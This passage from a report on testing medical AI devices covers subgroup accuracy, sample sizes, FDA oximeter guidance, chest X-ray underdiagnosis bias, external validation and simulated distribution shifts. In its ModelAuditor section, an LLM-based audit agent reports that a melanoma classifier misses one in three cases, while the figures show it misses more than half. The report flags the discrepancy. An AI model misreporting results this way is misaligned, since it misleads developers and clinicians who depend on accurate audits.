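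A company therefore has to choose which measure matters most for its device. If the device sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, a missed case means a delay, so equal sensitivity seems the better aim. If a doctor acts on the percentage the device reports, calibration matters more. The proofs rule out only exact equality, so the conflict is mild when groups have nearly the same prevalence. With prevalences of 10% and 11% in the example above, the false positive rates would be 10% and 11.1%.

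### How many patients a subgroup needs

To estimate sensitivity to within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence, a company needs about this many positive cases:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

For an expected sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, the company needs 139 patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have the disease and the company tests them as they arrive, it must test about 2,800 to find that many. To get the same precision in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, with the disease equally common there, it must test about 28,000. Specificity is much easier to estimate. About 2,800 of the 28,000 would belong to the small group, and more than 2,600 of those would not have the disease, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within about one percentage point.

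Detecting a difference in accuracy between two groups takes more cases than estimating accuracy in one. If the true sensitivity is 90% in men and 85% in women, a study of 200 men and 200 women who have the condition will detect the gap only about a third of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore weak evidence that the device is equally sensitive in both sexes.

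These numbers refer to patients, not images. The FDA warns that treating repeated observations of the same patient as independent can make confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose each patient supplies two X-rays, and the device's errors on the two have a correlation of 0.8. Then 250 X-rays from 125 patients give about the same precision as 139 X-rays from 139 patients, so the second X-rays add little precision.

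### A numerical limit for pulse oximeters

The FDA has proposed a limit on differences between subgroups for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Oximeters convert the light signal into a reading using a calibration curve that the manufacturer has measured on volunteers, rather than a trained model of the kind used in AI devices. But the proposal is a rare example of a regulator specifying numerically how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

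The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft guidance that responds partly to concerns about skin pigmentation. The FDA recommends a laboratory study of at least 150 healthy adults, in which researchers lower each participant's blood oxygen and compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples. They sort participants into three groups on the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale (levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), with at least a quarter of participants in each. They then calculate the average error in each group. The largest difference between any two groups should be:

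- less than 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is between 70% and 85%
- less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%.

The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups must be below the limit. For example, at high saturation a measured difference of 1.2 points with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7 would fail. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by running a study too small to detect a difference. It also can't pass just because its oximeter is equally wrong for everyone, since there is a separate limit on overall error. Another criterion uses an instrument to measure skin colour where the sensor sits, so the result doesn't depend entirely on visual judgement.

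A diagnostic device would need to be tested on far more people for a similar guarantee. Suppose a company wants to show that sensitivity in one group is no more than five points below that in another. If sensitivity is really 90% in both, the company needs about 565 positive cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. If the disease has 5% prevalence and one group makes up a tenth of patients, finding enough cases in that group means testing about 113,000 people. The oximeter study can be small because researchers can lower the oxygen level of any volunteer and take 20 or more readings from each, but they can't do the same with pneumonia. However, healthy volunteers in a laboratory differ from intensive care patients, many of whom have poor circulation, which can also make an oximeter less accurate.

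Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders* that groups responding to the draft wanted the FDA to justify the larger sample and align its advice more closely with an international standard then in development. The document was still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it as "under construction", and Taylor reported in October that finishing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

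### Borrowing information from other groups

When a company can't recruit enough patients, it can use partial pooling, which combines a group's own result with the average for all groups:

estimate = w × group's own sensitivity + (1 − w) × average sensitivity

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true sensitivities across groups. A group with many positive cases has a small s, so its estimate stays close to its own result, while the estimate for a group with few positive cases moves towards the average.

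In the earlier example, the device flagged 14 of the 20 patients with both emphysema and a pneumothorax. Its measured sensitivity for this subgroup is therefore 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points, while its average sensitivity is 90%. If τ is 5 points, w is about 0.19 and the estimate is 86%. If τ is 10 points, the estimate is 80%. With 200 such patients and the same measured sensitivity, the estimate would be 76% even if τ were 5 points.

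Partial pooling assumes that nobody has a reason, before seeing the results, to expect one group to differ from the rest. That assumption is wrong here, because emphysema can look like a pneumothorax. Pooling would raise the estimate from 70% to 86% by using data from patients without emphysema. The method is more reasonable for a set of hospitals or age bands with no known peculiarities. Even then, the company has to estimate τ from the same data, which is hardly possible with only two or three groups. Pooling usually reduces the average error across all groups, but it overestimates accuracy in the groups where the device does worse, which are the main concern of a safety assessment. The company should therefore report the raw count alongside the pooled estimate.

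### Combined traits and subgroups nobody recorded

A device can work well for women and for older people but badly for older women. But a company can't simply check every combination of traits. With ten yes-or-no traits, an analyst can define 59,048 groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each trait. Testing all of them at the 5% level could produce nearly 3,000 false alarms even if the device is equally accurate in every group.

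Hidden stratification is harder to deal with. It occurs when a single diagnosis covers several kinds of case, the device is less accurate on some of them, and nobody recorded which kind each case was. Nakamura and colleagues needed CT scans to measure the pneumothoraces and discover that the Tokyo software missed most of the small ones.

The missing detail can be whether the patient has already been treated. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. Suppose 80% of the positive cases in an archive already have a drain, and a device finds 95% of those but only 60% of the others. Its overall sensitivity is 88%. Most patients who still need a diagnosis don't have a drain, so the device's sensitivity for them is much lower than 88%. Splitting the results by age, sex and race might not reveal this, because untreated patients can belong to any of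 those groups.

Software can search for such groups, which researchers call slices. A typical method clusters images by the list of numbers a network uses to represent each one, then ranks the clusters by the device's sensitivity. A doctor looks through the worst clusters to see what the patients have in common. If most of the missed cases in a cluster have no chest drain, for example, the company can define patients without a drain as a group and test the device on them.

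The search will also find clusters where measured sensitivity is low only by chance. Suppose the software forms 100 clusters with 20 positive cases each, and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. On average, about one cluster will have a measured sensitivity of 70% or less. Any 20 images have something in common, so a doctor who looks at that cluster's images may well find a shared feature.

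The best safeguard is to search one half of the data and test any suspicious slice on the other half. If there are too few cases for that, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the slices that the company reports. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than:

(rank ÷ number of slices) × accepted share of false discoveries

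The analyst then reports that slice and all those ranked before it. With 100 slices and an accepted share of 10%, the fifth-smallest p-value must be 0.005 or less. If the method reports 20 slices, about two are likely to be false. Neither safeguard covers kinds of patients missing from the test set. Guarantees for groups that nobody has named need different mathematics.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

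The best-known subgroup study in medical imaging is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained research models on public collections from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, and on all three combined (707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients). The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with some disease whom the model labels "no finding", meaning no sign of disease.

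In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was even higher for some combinations of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, for example, and patients under 20 who were Black or had Medicaid had some of the highest rates.

Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford data and in the combined data. The combined result is weak confirmation, because it includes the Boston and Stanford patients. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though the estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 X-rays. The confidence intervals come from training each model five times and testing it on the same patients each time, so they reflect variation between training runs but not uncertainty from the choice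 of patients.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients rather than making more errors of every kind. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the same pattern appears whenever one threshold applies to two groups whose scores differ by a constant amount, as in the example of older and younger patients. Differences in prevalence can produce such a gap. Disease was much rarer among patients under 20, so a well-calibrated model would give a young patient a lower risk than an older patient with a similar shadow, and more sick young patients would fall below the threshold. When the researchers instead calculated how often patients with a "no finding" result were ill, that rate was lower among women and younger people.

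Labelling errors could explain another part of the gap. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate in every subgroup. Labelling errors can create a gap even when their rate is the same in every subgroup. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 sick people in the first and 500 in the second. In both groups, a device misses 10% of the sick people and correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. The labelling software wrongly marks 2% of the healthy people as sick, which is 18 people in the first group and 10 in the second. The device correctly clears about 16 and 9 of them, but these are counted as missed cases. The underdiagnosis rate then appears to be 22% in the first group and 12% in the second, though the device is equally accurate in both.

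How patients entered the data also matters. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying. In the Boston data, insurance is closely tied to age, so the researchers left out Medicare patients. Age could also account for some of the differences by race or Medicaid status, so comparing patients of similar age would be fairer. On the other hand, labels based on doctors' reports could hide part of the problem. If doctors had missed disease more often in Black patients, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

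The study therefore gives good evidence of unequal measured error rates at a single threshold, but it can't show how much of the gap the models caused. The cause matters because separate thresholds for each group would help if the scores were shifted but would not correct bad labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that thresholds for small groups would be imprecise, that the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of traits, and that people don't always report their race or ethnicity consistently. Sometimes no pair of thresholds makes both error rates equal without deliberately worsening the results for one group. Age is a more practical basis for thresholds than race, since hospitals record it reliably.

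Newer models have similar gaps. A vision-language model learns from images and text, so a user can ask it about a finding in words. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested such a model on the Boston collection. Underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 entries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so the questions about thresholds and prevalence apply to these models too.

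### Whether equal accuracy carries over to another hospital

A company might remove a gap between groups at the hospitals that supplied its data but find that it returns elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested for this with 3,456 models trained on the Boston collection. The models covered four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Some used standard training, and others used methods designed to reduce these gaps, for example by giving more weight to patients from small groups or by removing information about age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of the image.

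Several of these methods worked on new patients from Boston. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best methods closed the gap with little change in AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on collections from other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The researchers compared 16 combinations of a task and a patient trait. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the trait was age, models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in three more. For pneumothorax and groups defined by sex and race,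 it was −0.50, so a company that chose the fairest model on its own data would have tended to pick one of the less fair models for other hospitals. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because gaps between small groups are hard to measure at any hospital.

Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic traits were often the fairest at new hospitals. Researchers measured the encoded information by keeping each model's internal representation fixed and training only a final step to predict age, sex or race from it. A company could use the same check when choosing between models. But the result is a correlation, and a model may encode a patient's age without using it in the diagnosis.

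A gap in sensitivity between two groups can appear at a new hospital even if the device detects the same condition equally well in both. Suppose the Tokyo software's sensitivities for large and small pneumothoraces (97.4% and 44.9%) apply equally to both sexes, and that 70% of cases at one hospital are large in women and in men. Sensitivity is then about 82% for both. If women at a second hospital come in earlier, so that only 40% of their cases are large, sensitivity there is about 66% for women and still 82% for men. Retraining the model to equalise sensitivity between the sexes on the first hospital's data would not help, because it is already equal there.

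In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should identify the kind of shift before trying to correct it. They use conditional independence tests, which check whether two things are still related once a third is held fixed. In the pneumothorax example, a company could test whether the size of the pneumothorax depends on the hospital among women who have one. If it does, the hospitals differ in more than prevalence, and adjusting for prevalence won't remove the gap. To test for a pure covariate shift, the company would compare women with similar X-rays and check whether the diagnosis depends on the hospital.

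In two medical applications, Schrouff and colleagues found cases where the real shift was more complex than researchers usually assume, so a correction designed for one simple type of shift could fail. The tests also have practical limits. Networks can recognise a hospital from its equipment alone, so a test on raw images will nearly always detect some difference, whether or not it affects accuracy. Both tests in the pneumothorax example also require confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital. If it has only a dozen women with a pneumothorax, the tests may find no difference just because there are too few cases to reveal one.

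## Testing at other sites and under simulated shifts

A company can check how its device performs on unfamiliar patients by testing it at hospitals that supplied no development data, or on existing data altered to imitate a different population. Testing at real hospitals gives better evidence, but each one takes time and money. Simulations are cheap and can cover conditions that no available hospital has, but they show only the effects of changes that someone thought of and knew how to imitate.

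### External validation

In an external validation, the company freezes the device, including its threshold, and runs it on patients from a site that had no part in development. It should test patients as they arrive, so that the mix of cases matches the site's. It should also keep the reference standard from the original test, because a new one can make accuracy appear to change. If the company retrains the model or moves the threshold after seeing the results, the site's data has become development data, and the next test needs a new site.

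As with the edema classifier at Stanford, how well a device seems to transfer depends on the measure used. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations, while specificity fell by up to 24%.

The best-known public test of this kind comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. In its pathology task, Camelyon17, a model has to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small square patches cut from slide images from five hospitals. Developers train the model on data from three hospitals and test it on data from the other two. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard baseline model and measured an accuracy of 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the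 other two. About half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score about 50%.

Camelyon17's final test set has 85,054 patches, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that they come from only ten slides at one hospital. A confidence interval that treated the patches as independent would extend about 0.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, but one badly stained slide could move the result much further. The new patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which probably inflates the 96.6% result. The five hospitals use only three types of scanner, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), so they don't provide five separate tests of equipment.

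The benchmark is still useful for showing how poorly internal scores can predict performance at a new hospital. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four network designs on Camelyon17. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) between 98.3% and 99.0% on data from a familiar hospital, but their balanced accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital ranged from 73.8% to 95.2%.

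Researchers now use Camelyon17 mostly to study foundation models, often as one part of a larger test. The PathoROB benchmark covers 34 medical centres, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to evaluate ten foundation models. PathoROB gives each model a robustness index. A poor score can be a warning sign, but the index doesn't measure the accuracy of a finished device.

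Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models on all 20 combinations of training and test hospital among the five in Camelyon17. More labelled data from the training hospital generally improved calibration at the test hospital. But in other pairs of datasets, where the tissue and the definition of a positive case also changed, more training labels often made calibration worse. When the AUC on the new data was below about 0.85, extra labels worsened calibration in 86–88% of the combinations, compared with 1–8% when it was above. A company whose device performs poorly at new hospitals may therefore gain nothing by collecting more data from the hospitals it already uses.

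### Leaving out one site at a time

Each hospital a company reserves for testing leaves one fewer for training. Leave-one-site-out testing avoids this. With data from five hospitals, the company trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on each hospital once. It then trains the final model on all five.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well this method predicts accuracy at a new site. They had 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn, used the other four to predict a model's AUC on it, and then measured the actual AUC. They also compared leaving out whole sources with the more usual method of mixing all recordings and splitting them at random.

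For one neural network, random splitting overestimated the AUC by 0.112 on average, while leaving out whole sources underestimated it by only 0.006. But the individual errors from leaving out whole sources had a standard deviation of 0.137, so their average was close to zero mainly because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A company makes only one prediction, and it could easily be wrong by 0.1. Leaving out whole sources still had the smaller typical error for all four types of model, on both versions of AUC. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only five sources.

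Leave-one-site-out testing evaluates a training method rather than the device the company will sell. Each round trains a different model, and the final one, trained on every site, has not been tested at an unfamiliar hospital. The extra site should make it slightly better than the others, but a regulator judging a particular device has good reason to ask for external validation as well.

The test also has to withhold anything that a new hospital wouldn't have. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a separate baseline for each hospital. The researchers excluded 20 hospitals from training, so the model had to make predictions there without a baseline. If a company's software makes a similar local adjustment, testing it on new patients from the training hospitals would overstate its accuracy elsewhere.

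### The average site and the next site

Suppose a company has tested its device at ten outside hospitals. The mean AUC is 0.85, and the standard deviation between hospitals, τ, is 0.04. From these results, the company can calculate a confidence interval for the average AUC across hospitals of this kind and a prediction interval for the AUC at one more hospital.

95% confidence interval = mean ± t(k−1) × SE

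95% prediction interval = mean ± t(k−2) × √(τ² + SE²)

Here k is the number of hospitals and SE is the standard error of the mean. If each hospital tested enough patients to make its own sampling error negligible, SE is τ ÷ √k. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, with k−1 or k−2 degrees of freedom. It is close to 1.96 when there are many hospitals and much larger when there are few.

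With ten hospitals, SE is 0.0126 and the square root is 0.042. The multiplier for the prediction interval is 2.31, so the interval is 0.85 ± 0.097. With the same mean and τ, other numbers of hospitals give these results:

| Hospitals | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.26 to 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
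| 10 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.93 |

Testing at more hospitals shrinks the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than about 0.77 to 0.93, because the hospitals themselves differ. To narrow it further, the company would have to make the device perform more consistently across hospitals.

With three hospitals, the prediction interval is uninformative because it covers every AUC from 0.5, the score of a useless device, to 1, the maximum. The multiplier is 12.7 because three results give a poor estimate of how much hospitals vary. If the three results have a standard deviation of 0.04, the true standard deviation across hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. Testing at three sites, the FDA's example of what may be appropriate, can therefore expose a serious failure but can't predict the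 result at a fourth. With four sites, the median among devices whose study locations are public, the interval would still run from 0.66 to above 1.

Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, recommend converting each AUC to its log odds, ln[AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)], calculating the prediction interval on that scale and converting back. The interval formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but in their simulations AUCs often had a skewed distribution across studies. For a heart disease risk score tested in 25 general practices, the conversion changed the prediction interval from 0.69–0.97 to 0.67–0.92. In the ten-hospital example it would give about 0.73 to 0.92. With three hospitals, the interval would at least stay below 1, but would start at about 0.05.

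*Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) proposes another formula for small numbers of sites. It performed well with as few as three studies, though it also assumes a bell curve. A better formula can make an interval more trustworthy, but a few sites still provide little information about how much hospitals differ.

Sampling error makes measured AUCs vary between hospitals even if the device is equally accurate at all of them. If each hospital tests 40 sick and 400 healthy patients and the true AUC is 0.85 everywhere, the measured AUCs will have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Analysts therefore estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true AUCs across hospitals, by removing the variation that sampling error explains. With small samples at a few hospitals, this estimate can be zero even if the device's accuracy does differ between hospitals.

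Calibration also varies between sites, as it did for the COVID-19 model that researchers tested in 16 countries. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports similar variation in a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average ratio of predicted to actual cases was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. If nearly all the variation reflects real differences between the studies, the prediction interval for a new study is roughly 0.4 to 2.6.

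### Which hospitals take part

Snell and colleagues describe the prediction interval as applying to a "new but similar" study, which means the new hospital must be like a random draw from the pool that supplied the tested ones. Companies rarely choose hospitals at random. They tend to work with academic hospitals that volunteer, because those have research staff, digital archives and experts who can provide a reference standard. These hospitals may also have newer scanners, better-trained technicians and patients whom other doctors have already examined and referred.

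Adding more volunteer sites doesn't solve this. Data from thirty academic hospitals could give a prediction interval for AUC of 0.77 to 0.93, while the AUC at a typical rural clinic was 0.70. The interval would be correct for academic hospitals, but nothing in the calculation would show that it didn't apply to the clinic.

The Wells score, a checklist for deep vein thrombosis, shows how much performance can drop in a new population. Doctors developed it for outpatients. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, when researchers applied it to hospital inpatients, it separated those with and without a clot only slightly better than chance. Testing it only at outpatient clinics, however many, would not have revealed this problem.

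Excluding sites for statistical reasons can also narrow the pool. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* left out one surgical centre at a time and calculated prediction intervals for a new centre, but used only the seven of its 11 centres that had contributed at least 50 patients. This made the estimates more stable, but the intervals best describe centres that contributed more patients.

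A company could come closer to meeting the assumption by listing all the hospitals that might buy the device, choosing some at random and reporting how many refused to take part. It could also calculate separate intervals for academic hospitals and small clinics. Each group would then need about ten sites of its own, which is probably why companies seldom do this.

### Altering the test data

The simplest simulation changes the images. For example, a company can darken its test X-rays by 20%, blur them, add noise or lower their contrast, then measure sensitivity again at the usual threshold. The correct diagnosis stays the same if the change is too mild to hide the disease. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 40 such changes for eight types of medical image, 28 of them specific to medicine. On questions about images, the medical models lost under 20% of their performance,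 while Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model, lost 54%.

A company can imitate a different patient population by resampling its test set. Suppose the set contains 120 large pneumothoraces and 80 small ones. The company can redraw the cases so that 80% are small, as they might be at a walk-in clinic, or weight them to the same effect. Overall sensitivity changes with the mix, as in the Tokyo example, but the result still depends on the same 80 small cases, so drawing a thousand from them adds no information. The method also assumes that small pneumothoraces at the clinic look like the archived ones, which may have come from better X-ray machines.

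The FDA's laboratories have developed research tools for both generalisability and synthetic imaging. One of them, DRAGen, is meant for small test sets. It blends test images in groups of three to create many intermediate images, and records the model's answer for each. In the FDA researchers' chest X-ray experiments, models tended to give one answer for most of these intermediate images, and they gave that same answer too often for patients from groups missing from the training data. The tool can therefore warn of a bias, but it can't measure accuracy, because a blended image has no true diagnosis.

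Another FDA project, VICTRE, simulates the whole examination, from the anatomy of the breast to the physics of the X-rays. In 2018 its researchers ran a mammography trial on 2,986 virtual patients. The trial favoured three-dimensional over two-dimensional imaging, as a clinical trial with real women had done. A later FDA dataset, M-SYNTH, varies breast density, radiation dose and the size and density of lesions so developers can see how each affects a detection model. The researchers know where every lesion is because they use software to place them. But the virtual and clinical trials' agreement on which imaging technique is better doesn't establish that a detection model will have the same sensitivity in virtual and real patients.

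In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA suggests that companies talk to it early if they plan to use novel validation methods. That advice seems to apply to most of these simulations.

### ModelAuditor

Choosing which changes to simulate takes expertise. Kuhn and Buettner's ModelAuditor, an agent built on a large language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their study), is meant to automate the choice. A developer supplies a trained image model and some test data, and answers questions about where the model will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which metrics to calculate and which of 22 image changes to apply. The software runs the tests on a tenth of the data, and the agent writes a report with suggestions for retraining. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 cents.

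Kuhn and Buettner used an agent to test a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would photograph patients with smartphones. Modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The agent reported that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means that it misses more than half, so a developer would have to check the agent's report against the numbers.

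The classifier's AUC then fell by more than 15% on a separate collection of skin photographs, which Kuhn and Buettner treat as confirmation of the audit. Those photographs had uneven lighting, but also off-centre lesions and cluttered backgrounds, so the fall doesn't show that the agent had correctly identified the cause or size of the loss.

Their main experiment tested the agent's advice. They retrained each network while randomly altering its training images in the ways the agent recommended, and compared this with AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations. On Camelyon17, balanced accuracy was:

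| Network | Familiar hospital, original training | New hospital, original training | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

Kuhn and Buettner report that the agent's advice recovers 15–25% of lost performance, but by these figures it recovered 29% to 70% of the loss in balanced accuracy, depending on the network. AutoAugment alone recovered 28% to 52%, so much of the benefit came simply from altering the training images. On chest X-rays from a new source, the agent's advice beat AutoAugment by at most 0.7 percentage points of AUC. The advice made more difference on skin images from an Australian clinic, where AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three of the four networks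 and the agent's advice raised all four, though one by only 0.2 points.

These results are good evidence that the agent gives useful training advice. They don't show that a simulated loss predicts a real one, because the study never compares the two numerically. All 22 changes alter the image but not the patient's disease, so a device that misses mild cases could pass an audit.

### Whether simulated losses predict real ones

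The main objection to simulated shifts is that a device could pass tests under them and still fail at a real hospital. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with 18 pneumonia classifiers, each trained on chest X-rays from one of two makes of scanner, Philips or IDC. The study measured how much each classifier's performance changed on real X-rays from the other make, after matching the patients by age and pneumonia prevalence.

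The researchers tried to predict those changes in two ways. They altered the original test images with fixed amounts of blur, sharpening, brightness or contrast, and they used a generative model that had learned how scanners affect images. The model encodes an X-ray, switches the recorded scanner from one make to the other, and produces an image that should show the patient's anatomy as the other scanner would have captured it.

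The generated images predicted the real changes much better, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations. Performance fell when classifiers moved to Philips images but rose when they moved to IDC images. The simple alterations did worse partly because they didn't predict the rise, since damaging an image seldom makes it easier to read. The 0.93 may also overstate the method's accuracy, because it pools both moves, and a simulation that only distinguished the good move from the bad one would already score well. A measure based on how the classifiers ranked was lower, at 0.49.

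The method worked less well on mammograms, where the classifiers estimated breast density. The correlation across three new scanners was 0.69, and the generated images underestimated the real losses, especially for one older scanner. For another scanner, the simple alterations were slightly more accurate.

The generative model also needs images from the new scanner, though not diagnoses. A company could therefore use it for a hospital that can send many unlabelled X-rays, but not for a scanner that nobody has used yet. The model changes only the traits that the researchers recorded, here scanner and sex. If patients at the new hospital also have milder disease, the generated images won't show it.

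In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison, using models that label each part of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They compared the models' performance on artificially degraded photographs with their performance on real ones taken at night or in bad weather. Averaged over 15 artificial changes, the correlation was 0.76, and they conclude that such tests are a reliable stand-in when comparing models. But individual simulations varied greatly. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), while artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), as did changes in brightness for performance at night (0.27). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

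Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real losses in performance would not be enough to certify a device. Suppose three devices lose 1, 2 and 3 points of sensitivity in a simulation, and 5, 10 and 15 points at a real hospital. The correlation is 1, so a buyer could use the simulation to choose the device that loses the least. But if a company quoted the simulated loss, the real loss would be five times as large.

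Failing a realistic simulation is more informative than passing one. If slightly darker images halve a device's sensitivity, a hospital with darker images has reason to worry, but a device that passes this test may still fail there for some other reason. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends artificial image changes as a starting point for researchers who can't get data from several sites. It describes them as better than testing at a single site alone, but not a replacement for real-world validation.

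### Tests derived from a written specification

Developers who choose their own simulations can choose easy ones. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose that developers first list the conditions a model must handle in its intended use, and then derive the tests from them. The researchers examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness tests. A third had evidence of consistent performance across several datasets, but only 9.8% had results from external sites.

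One of their examples is software that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its specification covers scanners from the top four manufacturers, different image contrasts and resolutions, cropped images, common imaging faults and the major organs. It also includes the conditions under which the software may decline to answer, such as low image quality. Each item should translate into a few measurable tests. These tests would replace the common research practice of searching for any small image change that makes a model fail, since many such changes would never occur in a hospital.

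For a pneumothorax device, part of a specification might look like this:

| Condition of use | Test |
|---|---|
| X-ray machines from four manufacturers | Real X-rays from each make |
| Exposure up to 20% above or below normal | Altered copies of stored X-rays |
| Mostly small pneumothoraces | Stored cases, resampled so that 70% are small |
| Patients with emphysema | New patients with emphysema |

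The company would also have to state a metric, a pass mark and a number of cases for every row. Xian and colleagues' examples include none of these, only the statement that the software "has been extensively tested" under the listed conditions, which a company could claim after almost any test.

One advantage of a specification is that a hospital can see what it leaves out. If the list doesn't mention portable X-ray machines, a hospital that relies on them knows to ask about them. But a company that writes its own list has a reason to leave out the conditions its device handles badly. Xian and colleagues want the wider research community to endorse specifications for each task, and Tamponi and colleagues call for European standards specific to each field of use, with a shared and regularly updated collection of tests. Neither group has tried its proposal on a device, so nobody yet knows whether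 devices that meet a specification do better at new hospitals.

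## Estimating accuracy in a new population without labels

A company often has a new hospital's X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses. As the example of the two worlds showed, it can't work out the device's accuracy there without an assumption that links the two populations. Methods differ mainly in which assumption they need and how easy it is to tell if that assumption is wrong.

### Reweighting the test patients

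Suppose a company tested its device on 1,000 patients. It was right for 95% of the 800 patients under 65 and for 80% of the 200 older ones, so its overall accuracy was 92%. At the new hospital, 70% of patients are 65 or over. Importance weighting counts each test patient more or less, so that the test set has the hospital's mix of patients:

w(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_test(x)

estimated accuracy = sum of the weights of patients the device got right ÷ sum of all the weights

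Here x is the patient's age group. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, and each older patient gets 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. The estimated accuracy is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 80% = 84.5%.

The estimate now depends mostly on 200 people, so it is less precise than the original figure. A common measure of the loss is:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

In this example, the effective sample size is about 390, and the margin of error grows from under two percentage points to nearly four. If only ten of the 1,000 test patients had been older, the effective sample size would have been about 20.

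The company needed only the ages of the hospital's patients for this calculation. But the estimate is right only if older patients there resemble the older test patients in everything that affects the device's accuracy. If older patients at the hospital more often have old scars that look like disease, and the device is right for only 60% of them, its true accuracy is 70.5%. This is a concept shift, and the estimate stays at 84.5% because the ages haven't changed. The effective sample size doesn't change either, so it can't be used to detect the error.

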